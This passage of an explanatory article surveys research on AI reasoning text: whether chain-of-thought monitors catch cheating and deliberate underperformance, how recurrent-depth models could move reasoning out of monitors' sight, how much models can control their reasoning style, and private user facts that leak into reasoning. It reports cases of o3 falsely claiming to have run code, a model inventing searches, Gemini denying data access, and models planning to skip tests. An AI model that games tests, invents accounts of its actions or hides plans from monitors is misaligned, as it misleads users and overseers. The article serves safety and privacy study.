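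The researchers then trained models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search record of a different one. Accuracy stayed high whether all the records were swapped or all were correct, and dipped only when the training data mixed the two. Kambhampati and colleagues think that a consistent pattern in the training text may help a model more than the text's meaning does. They also tested a model on an empty grid with no walls, where A* needs very little searching. The model often wrote very long records, in many cases reaching its length limit, so a long chain of thought is poor evidence that a problem was hard.

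The swapped records show that text can improve a model's answers without meaning what it appears to mean. The text of a large commercial model could still be meaningful, because the maze models learned to imitate one rigid format, while a large model starts from ordinary language. When a large model writes that it will skip the tests and then skips them, a reader could have predicted the action from the sentence. Such sentences are why reading the reasoning helped OpenAI's monitor catch cheating.

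Kambhampati and colleagues say that the passages that make sense may do so by accident, and may make less sense as developers train harder on answers alone. They would accept this because they want models free to write whatever improves their answers, readable or not, and would base trust on checking the solutions. Checking solutions works for a maze or a proof, but there may be no complete check of the result when an agent has spent a day changing a company's software. Developers most want a monitor in that situation.

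### Text that is incomplete but informative

OpenAI's researchers also think that complete faithfulness is the wrong standard. It is stricter than a monitor needs, Guan and colleagues argue, and may be impossible to measure. They ask whether a monitor can predict some particular fact about the model's behaviour, and OpenAI built 13 evaluations in December 2025 to test this in three ways:

- Change something in the prompt, as the hint test does, and see whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
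- Set a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as one that needs a particular theorem, and see whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Choose a fact about the outcome that researchers can verify, such as cheating on a coding task, and see whether the monitor can predict it.

In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

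In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Among models of equal ability, a smaller one that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, though it used more compute. The main exception was a test of whether a model's reasoning shows that it is flattering the user, on which monitors did very badly. Young had found a similar weakness in open-weight models, which acknowledged only 53.9% of hints based on an expert's opinion.

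OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. The reasoning a model wrote before answering these questions helped monitors more than the answers did. So someone who can read the raw text can later recover at least some of what a model first leaves out.

Chance can distort these scores as it does in the hint test. Researchers run each problem 30 times with the change to the prompt and 30 times without it. If the change does nothing, chance will still make the behaviour look more common in about half of the problems, and the monitor then loses points for failing to explain an effect that doesn't exist. Late in one OpenAI training run, monitorability appeared to fall on a test of whether models deliberately underperform. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to this error. The model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, and the remaining cases were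 mostly noise. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor.

This evidence comes from a developer testing its own models, and each test covers one kind of behaviour in an artificial setting. OpenAI notes that models may increasingly recognise such tests, and the hidden suspicion that Anthropic reported adds to this concern. Still, the results fit with the experiments on damaged steps, since monitors do best when the model has written at length, and planted errors did the most damage on hard tasks.

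The two camps disagree partly about which claim matters. Kambhampati and colleagues find that the text often doesn't lead logically to the solution, while OpenAI finds that a monitor can usually use it to catch misbehavior. Both findings can be right, because a monitor searching for plans to cheat needs only one revealing sentence. But a user who accepts an answer because the steps look sound is relying on logic that nobody has checked. Neither finding shows that a model isn't planning to cheat when its reasoning contains no such sentence.

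### Reasoning that never becomes text

All of this evidence comes from models that have to write to do long calculations, because their layers run only once for each token. Recurrent depth relaxes that limit by running some of the layers repeatedly before the model produces the next token. For example, a hypothetical 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers ten times does as much work per token as an ordinary 240-layer model. The intermediate results stay inside the model as numbers, so monitors cannot read them as text.

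On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use this technique. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reprints part of a TechCrunch article about the report, adds that Astra's use of it is reportedly limited. It also quotes a response from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that OpenAI had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models and that this was "a core goal of our current research program". In the quoted response, Pachocki does not confirm or deny that Astra uses recurrent depth, or say how much of its reasoning might happen that way.

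The critics worried mostly about what could come next. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until monitoring stopped working. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt expected that unwritten reasoning could scale up faster than written reasoning, until a model did almost all of its reasoning internally. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, thought laws might be needed to stop a race between companies.

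Ordinary growth in model size tends to have the same effect, though a weaker one. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a larger model does more computing for each token, so it can work out more without writing it down. OpenAI's two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, but they are weak evidence about much larger runs or a different design.

OpenAI has the tools to test this. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that the company would publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A single score for Astra would show how well monitors do on the monitorability tests, but to isolate the effect of recurrence, OpenAI would have to compare versions of one model that differ only in how often the layers repeat. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the version without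 repetition needs to write its steps down.

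## What odd style and personal-sounding remarks in the reasoning mean

A model's written reasoning often sounds very different from its answers. It is full of "Hmm" and "Wait". Some of it drops articles or switches between English and Chinese, and its tone can be flatter than the polite reply that follows. Occasionally the model mentions something only a person could have done, such as remembering a lesson at school.

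Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something that researchers can look for:

| Possible cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Imitation of people, or of another model's reasoning | Models trained on the same text share the quirk, whatever their size |
| Reward for correct answers, whatever the style | The quirk becomes more common during reinforcement learning, and suppressing it costs accuracy |
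| Pressure to be brief | The quirk gets stronger when training penalises length |
| No personality training on the reasoning | The same model sounds different in its reasoning and its answers |

The causes can combine. Reinforcement learning can only reward a phrase that the model already writes sometimes, so the model may first learn a phrase by imitation and then write it often because of the reward.

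### "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay"

The best-known example is in DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, an early version of R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any example reasoning and rewarded it only for correct answers and correct formatting. At one stage of training, "wait" suddenly became much more common in the model's reasoning. Since the reward didn't depend on the word, the model must have learned it from ordinary text, and the reward for correct answers then made it frequent.

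Other models picked up the habit of using hesitation words from R1. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared models built on the same base model but trained on different reasoning text. A model trained on only about 1,000 samples of R1's reasoning used these words much as DeepSeek's own copy of R1 did, though that copy had learned from about 800,000. QwQ-32B, which had a different training recipe, had somewhat different habits. DeepSeek's copies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were nearly alike.

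The first word of a model's reasoning can be so predictable that it carries almost no information. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that "Okay" had a 99.89% probability of being the first word in one open-weight model and 99.52% in another. "Alright" accounted for nearly all the rest. "Okay" is therefore a nearly fixed opening in these models, not a sign that the model is relaxed or willing.

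### What happens when researchers force or ban "Wait"

Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2025 that the word "Wait" can be useful in a model's reasoning. When their model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word to make it continue. This raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

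Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, did the opposite. They gave "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words such a low score at every step that the model almost never chose them. A selection of their results:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% |
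| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| Kimi-VL, visual puzzles (EMMA-mini) | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |

The differences on the mathematics tests are small. With 30 problems and five runs of each, two percentage points is three attempts out of 150. The loss on visual puzzles is larger, and both visual models in the study lost some accuracy on all four image tests.

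The ban also covered "but", "check", "maybe" and "now", so it removed much more than words of hesitation. Even so, the models still checked their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B factored an equation and rejected a false root without using a banned word. That suggests the checking helps, rather than the word "Wait", which is just a common way to begin it. Forcing the word probably helps because it gets a model to check when it would otherwise have stopped.

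A "Wait" doesn't always introduce a change of mind, though. Hwang and colleagues cut reasoning off at successive points and measured how likely the model was to give the right answer from there. In successful attempts, the probability tended to jump instead of rising steadily. "Wait" usually introduced a new idea or a correction before the jump, but after it the model was mostly rechecking an answer it had already settled on. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise notes that "wait", "hold on" and "actually" are unreliable signs of a real change of approach.

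### Hesitation as a sign of doubt

If hesitation reflects uncertainty, it should be more common in reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and it often is. Hwang and colleagues measured the probability that DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter copy gave to "Wait" at the start of each new paragraph. It averaged 15.4% in reasoning that ended correctly and 25.75% in reasoning that ended wrongly.

Suppose this model gets 70% of problems right. If a randomly chosen paragraph of its reasoning starts with "Wait", the chance that the answer is right falls to about 58%. If the paragraph starts with anything else, the chance rises to about 73%. Neither result would justify accepting or rejecting an answer.

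*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) also found that phrases like "I think" and "I realize" were more common in incorrect mathematical explanations, and *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports more hedging in wrong answers from two models derived from R1. But hard problems lead to both more hesitation and more mistakes, so the wording may show only that the problem was hard, which the reader may already know.

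*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts while controlling for the problem, the model and the length of the reasoning. Wrong attempts contained about 0.4 more hedging words per 1,000 characters in one set of tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant in another. Self-corrections did not differ significantly in either set. By contrast, *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more recalculation and self-contradiction in one small model's failed attempts, even when compared with successful attempts of the same length.

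In their answers, by contrast, models often sound sure when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge at all. A reader shown one right answer and one wrong one, who assumed the more hedged answer was wrong and guessed when they were equally hedged, would be correct 56% of the time. Hesitant wording is therefore weak evidence of uncertainty unless someone has measured how well it predicts errors for that model and kind of task.

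### Switching between languages

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, and says that the mixing was worse when the training questions were themselves in several languages. When training R1, the version for general use, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

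Language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek rewarded the model according to the share of its words that were in the target language, so a 200-word passage with 180 English words would score 0.9 if the target were English. In DeepSeek's tests, this reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the result more readable.

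That drop in performance suggests that mixing languages helps the model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this with English and Chinese, and found that forcing a model to keep to one language lowered its accuracy, while encouraging it to switch at well-chosen points raised it. Blocking words can itself lower accuracy by pushing a model into unfamiliar phrasing, but that wouldn't explain why guided switching helped. The study also traced language mixing to the stage of training that rewards correct answers.

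*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved performance by up to 110%, probably because the restriction moved the reasoning into languages the model handled well. The study also found more mixing on harder tasks. In *x1* (2026), the benefit associated with more mixing was tiny, a net gain of 0.26% against 0.21% on one test. A switch into Chinese is therefore probably a by-product of training for correct answers, and it isn't evidence that the model is hiding something from an English reader.

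In arguing for hiding the reasoning, OpenAI predicted that a developer that shows it will want to train it. DeepSeek is the closest documented case. It shows users R1's reasoning, and it used a language reward to make that reasoning readable. It also used a safety reward that scored the reasoning along with the answer, which is the kind of pressure OpenAI's researchers warn against. However, DeepSeek kept its helpfulness reward off the reasoning to avoid interfering with it, and its paper doesn't give public display as the motive for training the reasoning.

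Kambhampati and colleagues see the correction as a different kind of mistake. They think DeepSeek changed text that helps the model in order to make the text look more like human thought.

### Clipped sentences and a flat voice

Clipped reasoning on the earlier divisor problem might read, to invent an example, "Need gcd. 1071 less 2×462 leaves 147. Continue." The evidence about this style is mostly anecdotal. Pressure to be brief is an obvious explanation, since every token costs money and a missing "the" rarely changes the result. Rewarding only correct answers could also produce it, because that reward doesn't depend on grammar. A developer could separate the two explanations by training the same model with and without a length penalty and counting articles such as "the" in each version's reasoning.

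Training for brevity doesn't have to produce broken sentences. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a trillion-parameter model that learned to reason without human examples. Partway through training, they chose its shortest correct solutions, had the model remove redundant passages, and trained the original base model on the result. On competition problems that all the tested models solved, the final version used fewer than half as many tokens as each of four rivals. It still wrote in numbered steps with headings.

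Brevity can't explain every kind of strange wording. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that used "disclaim", "illusions" and "watchers" in ways that are hard to understand. Such words make the reasoning longer without any clear purpose. They may be a harmless habit that training didn't discourage, or they may be useful to the model, and samples alone can't settle which.

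The flat voice of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning has a better-documented cause. Anthropic left the reasoning out of Claude's character training to give the model "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to reach an answer. The detached tone is therefore not evidence that the model has a colder attitude than its friendly answers suggest.

R1's reasoning sounds chattier than Claude's because DeepSeek wanted it to. Before the main reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style and trained the model on them. If R1 seems more open or more human than Claude, that partly reflects the two companies' decisions about training data.

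### Memories and searches that never happened

Tang and colleagues give some of the clearest published examples of human-sounding remarks. Their model wrote that it might be having a "brain fart" during an algebra problem and that it would "wing it" on another. Under the heading "Genius Idea", it wrote, "I think I've heard of this problem before." Tang and colleagues suggest that the model picked up such phrases from internet forums and other informal writing. This is plausible because nobody gave the model human-written reasoning to imitate, although a base model's training text may now include other models' reasoning too. They chose these samples by hand and don't report how often such remarks appear. The evidence for remarks about school lessons or a human body is also anecdotal.

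"I've heard of this problem before" could be true in the limited sense that the problem was in the model's training text, but the remark is poor evidence even of that. The model then wrote that two moves would clear a chessboard, but the two it listed change only the first row and the first column.

The same model also claimed to search for information. Asked how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn, it guessed 20 and then wrote that it had "found a reference to a similar problem" that confirmed this. The correct number is 110, because each of the 11 horizontal lines forms a triangle with the diagonal and each of the 11 vertical lines, except where all three meet at one point. On a question about a cylindrical tank lying on its side, it wrote "Looking up similar problems" and produced a correct formula. Tang and colleagues describe no search tool in its training.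 The model claimed to search both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the claim did not show that either answer was reliable.

Models make similar claims in their answers. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and in one conversation claimed to have used its own laptop. Transluce suggested several causes, including that o3 no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to invent an account when a user asked how it had reached a result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects complaints from users at the time, including one that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". These cases come from o3's answers because outsiders couldn't read its raw reasoning, and the user complaints are anecdotes.

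People write "I remember this from school" just before they state a rule, and a model that has learned from their writing may do the same, so a personal anecdote in the reasoning is not evidence that the model has a personal past. A claimed action is easier to check than a claimed memory, because a search or a program run would appear in the action log.

Some human-sounding remarks are still useful to a reader. Before guessing 20 triangles, the model wrote that it would make an educated guess "given the time I've invested". Tang and colleagues found that it tended to guess as it neared its length limit. An unfinished answer earned no reward, whereas a guess might. A reader could correctly tell from the remark that a guess was coming, though the remark isn't evidence of impatience.

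### How far a model can choose its style

If a model could easily change the style of its reasoning, a reader might suspect that it had chosen the quirks for effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

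The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept doing so. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both lowered scores, and the additional reinforcement learning cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly.

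OpenAI finds it reassuring when a model can't write its reasoning in lowercase on request, because such a model may also be unable to disguise a plan there. But OpenAI acknowledges that the ability to follow a user's instruction is only a stand-in for the ability to hide something from a monitor.

Van Deventer and colleagues found that on four tasks, including writing in capitals, about 98% of failed attempts broke the rule at the first word, usually by starting with "Okay". When they banned "Okay" and "Alright" from that position only, average compliance across eight tasks rose from 7.8% to 25.4% in one model and from 2.9% to 22.5% in another. Adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised compliance further, to 49.0% and 37.4%.

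So these models can write in other styles to some extent, but a strong habit usually stops them from starting. The habit varies between models. GLM-5.2, a newer open-weight model, followed the instructions about half the time with no help. The tasks differed from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but this result is a reason not to treat 15.4% as an upper limit.

The results were different for instructions to leave something out. Starting the model off with compliant text did little to help it avoid a given word, and models that were good at adding markers or changing style tended to be slightly worse at omission. Hiding a plan is closer to omission than to those other tasks, so a low average score on mostly stylistic tasks is better evidence that quirks are habits than that a model can't conceal anything.

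### Whether readable text is the text that helps

Reasoning can help a model without being easy for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events, using four kinds of text: R1's raw reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short, program-generated step-by-step solutions that were certain to be correct. They also asked 100 people to rate the texts, with 25 people rating each kind.

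Training on R1's raw reasoning produced the most accurate student model in three of the four cases. But people rated that reasoning the hardest to follow, at 3.46 out of 5, and found it far more demanding and frustrating to read. The program's solutions scored 4.84 for how easy they were to follow, but were among the worst for training.

This shows that text can be good training material without being pleasant to read, but it doesn't show that untidiness helps. R1's text was also longer and contained more intermediate steps, so the student models had more to learn from. And text that is good for training a student isn't necessarily the text that helped R1 itself.

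In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used weaker models instead of people as readers. They gave a weak model longer and longer opening parts of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often it could finish the problem. Across 84,396 texts from 12 models, the more accurate models' reasoning tended to help the weak reader less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which was third in accuracy, ranked first. One reason for the overall trend may be that strong models skip steps they don't need to write down.

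Tang and colleagues' results also count against a fixed trade-off. A language model acting as judge preferred their model's reasoning to that of four strong rivals for clarity and logic. Student models trained on 100,000 samples of this reasoning did better than those trained on 800,000 samples from R1, scoring 78.4 against 72.6 in one comparison. The team's model was newer and much larger than R1, which probably explains some of the gap, and no people rated the text. Still, the text came out fairly readable even though the team had rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, not readability.

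### The voice of a summary

Most users of Claude, GPT and Gemini see only summaries, so any quirk they find may have come from the summariser. The phrase "hint of that charm" in OpenAI's sample summary about the capital of France may reflect the tone of the raw reasoning or just the summariser's style. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" encourage readers to describe a system as thinking. A summariser can add such phrases to reasoning that lacked them.

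A summary can also remove quirks. Bhambri and colleagues told their summariser to be concise, focus on key events and outcomes, and stay under 100 words. A summary written that way would probably omit "Wait", even if the original model wrote it often. A smooth summary is therefore no evidence that the reasoning went smoothly, and someone who can read only the summary couldn't use hesitation to spot errors, even if the link between the two were well tested.

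## Private facts about users in the reasoning

The personal facts a model writes about a user are often true. They come from the user's messages and files, memories saved from earlier conversations, and the results the model's tools return. Google's *building personal intelligence* explains that a user's emails and photos often far exceed the million tokens Gemini 3 can take in at once, so Google's software picks out the relevant pieces and adds them to the model's input.

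The model then has to decide which of these facts to use, and it often does so in its written reasoning. For example, to work out whether a restaurant needs the user's age, it tends to write the age down. The age stays in the reasoning even if the model leaves it out of the answer.

In *Developer Discovers Google Gemini Accessing Personal Context Data*, the programmer JakaJancar describes asking Gemini a basic programming question and getting an answer that mentioned their earlier use of a tool called Alembic. Gemini at first replied that it had no access to personal information, but the text under "Show thinking" referred to that earlier use.

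### How *Leaky Thoughts* measured it

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025), the most detailed study of the problem, tested 17 open-weight models, including both ordinary and reasoning models, and ran a smaller test on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The main test used 20 invented people with 26 facts each, such as age, medications, religion and favourite food. Each prompt gave the model one person's whole profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and a question asking it to share one of the facts. The eight tasks produced 4,160 prompts, each labelled by whether sharing the fact was appropriate. For example, a doctor's office may have the patient's age, but a restaurant has no need for it.

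The instructions told the model to share only what the task required. They also told it to protect the facts in its reasoning by writing placeholders, such as the word "age" in angle brackets. The researchers calculated two scores:

- Usefulness = the share of appropriate requests in which the model gave the fact.
- Privacy = the share of all prompts in which the text contained no fact that the model should have withheld.

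GPT-4o mini picked out the personal facts in each text, and software compared them with the profile. As a check, the researchers ran the larger GPT-4o on 100 reasoning texts. GPT-4o mini had found at least as much as GPT-4o in 93 of them.

Most models almost never used placeholders in their reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 did so most often, in 5.4% of texts. Real facts were far more common:

| Reasoning model | Reasoning texts with a real fact from the profile | Answers with a fact the model should have withheld |
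|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 4.7% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 51.4% | 8.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.6% | 12.6% |
| s1-32B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 78.0% | 32.4% |

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the middle column appears to include facts that the recipient was entitled to. Every question also names a fact, which makes the model more likely to restate it. Green and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. They read 100 of the reasoning texts that contained private facts and classed about three quarters of the cases as plain recall of a single fact.

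Misjudging what the situation called for was the most common cause of leaks in the answers, at 39.8%. Only 9.4% came from reasoning that continued into the answer, so cleaning up the reasoning would leave most answer leaks in place.

In a second test, agents carried out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites, taking up to ten actions per task. The privacy score was the share of tasks in which no action leaked anything. The reasoning versions of two smaller models leaked significantly less than the ordinary versions. DeepSeek-R1 completed more tasks than DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, but its privacy score was 91.4%, compared with 96.2% for V3, a difference that could be due to chance. In the question test, by contrast, s1.1 scored 27 points lower for privacy than the ordinary model it came from. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably make a model's answers or actions more or less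 private.

### Longer reasoning, and reasoning with the facts removed

Green and colleagues then made three models reason for fixed lengths, adding phrases such as "But, wait" when a model tried to stop early. As the reasoning grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of reasoning texts with private facts rose by about 12 percentage points on average, while the answers became about 10 points more private. Two of the models also became less useful, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, because they were more cautious about sharing anything, including facts they should have shared. Length may not be the only cause, since "But, wait" also prompts a model to reconsider.

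As a remedy, the researchers let the model finish reasoning, replaced every personal fact in the text with a placeholder, and had the model answer from the edited version. Across eight models, this made answers about 3 points more private and 8 points less useful. One 70-billion-parameter model lost 15 points of usefulness.

Deleting private facts from the reasoning barely changed how well R1 and QwQ protected users' privacy. In a follow-up, the researchers changed details in the reasoning, such as "Female" to "Woman", and these two models were the most likely to use the original wording from the prompt. Deletion does little if the model can still read the fact in the profile.

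The model becomes less useful because it has to work from the edited text. A developer could avoid this by filtering only the copy that people see or that goes into a log. But an attacker could still get the model to repeat its unfiltered reasoning in the answer. When Green and colleagues tried this, the copied reasoning revealed at least one private fact that a similar attack on the model's instructions did not, in 24.7% of cases on average.

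### Newer models, other people's records and inferred facts

Later work finds the same problem in newer models, and with facts about people other than the user. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models three invented records in settings such as a hospital's patient portal, and told them to give each person only their own data. The logged-in user then asked about someone else. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies contained protected facts in the reasoning but not in the answer.

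Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut the share of answers that leaked personal data from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked it when the reasoning was included. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. One model, Olmo 3 7B Think, restated protected records in up to 32% of replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data. The pink elephant effect, in which trying not to think of something brings it to mind, therefore explains only part of the problem.

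A model's refusal to answer can also reveal a protected fact, even if no one sees the reasoning. When the user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B checked the record in its reasoning before responding. It refused to answer for 75% of people who had a diagnosis but only 25% of those who didn't, so a refusal was a strong hint that the person had one. For most of the other people without a diagnosis, it told the user "no".

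Models also write down facts that appear nowhere in their input. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing an expense report for the user's manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. From these it infers, and reports, that the user may be looking for another job.

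The researchers ran 1,000 tasks of this kind on four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The unnecessary conclusion appeared in 82.4% of reasoning texts and 81.4% of answers. In 11.0% of cases it appeared only in the reasoning, and only then would hiding the reasoning have kept it from readers. The tasks were designed to bring out such conclusions, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

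It is less clear whether more reasoning always means more exposure. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) found that asking six models to work step by step raised the rate at which they restated personal data from 52.3% to 86.3%. But the prompts asked for the data outright and requested the steps as part of the reply, so the result provides little evidence about hidden reasoning. Allowing more tokens made little further difference for most of the models, though the rate for OpenAI's o3 kept rising, to 53%. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports that Qwen's reasoning models generally disclosed more to other agents than the versions without reasoning, but results from one pair of small models showed that reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model discloses.

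### Training models to leave facts out

In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the problem as a failure to follow instructions. They trained six models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions about format or style, such as to use bullet points or to write in the voice of Albert Einstein. None of the examples concerned privacy. They then told the models to keep passwords and the information behind them out of the reasoning.

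For the largest Qwen model tested, the privacy score for the reasoning rose from 11.8% to 90.0%, while the score for the answers stayed at about 99%. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 45% to 28%. *SALT* (2025) reports that adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes reduces leaks in the reasoning without a similar loss of accuracy, but the evidence comes from three fairly small models.

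Keeping private facts out of the reasoning conflicts with the case for candid reasoning. OpenAI found it reassuring that models have little control over their reasoning, but a model that can keep a password out of its reasoning on request may be able to keep other things out too. Puerto and colleagues used example texts instead of reinforcement learning partly to avoid making the reasoning less useful to monitors, but they didn't measure whether this worked.

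### Booking an eye test

In an invented example, Maria asks her assistant to book an eye test for next week. The assistant can see her health record, which lists diabetes, sertraline for depression, and folic acid since May. It can also see her calendar, which has a therapy session on Tuesday morning. The optician's form asks for her name, her phone number and whether she has diabetes.

The assistant's raw reasoning includes, "Diabetes, yes, the form asks. Sertraline for depression, not needed. Folic acid, maybe planning a pregnancy, don't mention. Therapy Tuesday morning, so Thursday at 3." The summary reads, "Worked around Tuesday's therapy session and confirmed that the form asks about diabetes." The assistant tells Maria, "You're booked in for Thursday at 3."

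| Fact | Raw reasoning | Summary | Form sent to the optician | Answer to Maria | Full server log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diabetes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Therapy session | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sertraline for depression | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guess about a pregnancy | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but only in the reasoning |

The optician receives only what the form asks for, and the answer reveals nothing private. But the summary mentions the therapy session, because the summariser kept it as the reason for choosing Thursday. Real summaries also reveal private facts. *Leaky Thoughts* tested Claude Sonnet 4 and found that about a third of its reasoning summaries contained a fact that the model should have withheld, compared with a tenth of its answers.

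If the developer hides the reasoning and the summary, Maria sees only the answer, but the server log doesn't change, assuming the developer logs the whole session. Deleting the reasoning from the log would remove only the guess about a pregnancy, since the health record and calendar are also there as input. The reasoning matters more if the company removes health records from its saved files but overlooks the parts the model copied into its reasoning.

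The guess may also be wrong, and Maria can't correct it if she never sees it. It can remain after one answer, because some systems return earlier reasoning to the model on later turns. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other people's records after the first turn and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of a record in 8 of the 57 conversations where its earlier reasoning had contained one.

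### Reasoning inside shared files

Hidden reasoning can also leave the developer's servers in encrypted form, inside session files that customers keep and sometimes publish. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that 315,320 hidden reasoning blocks from public repositories held 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. This is about one item of either kind per 570 blocks, far below the rates in tests that put personal facts in every prompt. But the people who published the files could not read the blocks to check them first.

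Anthropic now lets only the account that created an encrypted block, or an account linked to it, use the reasoning inside. If any other account sends the block back, the server drops the reasoning and continues. One reason Anthropic gives is privacy, since a person inspecting a transcript can't see what the block contains. Another is preventing distillation.

The rule covers Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but Anthropic's list doesn't include Opus 5.5. Accounts within the same organisation are linked automatically, so a colleague's account can still use the block. The rule makes sharing a file by mistake less harmful, but the block still contains the private facts, and the user can't read them.

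### Whose facts they are, and who is looking

The studies count a restated private fact as a leak no matter who reads it. Maria learns nothing new from seeing her own diagnosis, but showing it to her risks exposing it to other people, such as a colleague looking at her screen or a support worker to whom she sends a screenshot. An app might also copy the displayed text into an ordinary log file with weaker protection than her health record.

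In the hospital portal, reasoning shown to one patient may contain another patient's diagnosis, so the hospital has good reason to hide it. Keeping other patients' records out of the model's input would be better, because it would also protect against leaks in the answer. Otroshi Shahreza concludes that instructing the model isn't enough to ensure confidentiality.

Filtering the displayed text is a weaker safeguard. Ahrend and colleagues compared several filters and found that the best one depended on which model wrote the text. One filter, which used Claude Opus to look for personal data, scored 0.998 out of 1 on text from a Llama model but only 0.256 on text from a version of DeepSeek-R1.

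Hiding the reasoning also has a disadvantage for Maria, who would not learn that the assistant had guessed at a pregnancy or had read her therapy appointments to book an eye test. JakaJancar could challenge Gemini's denial only because the app displayed something about its reasoning.

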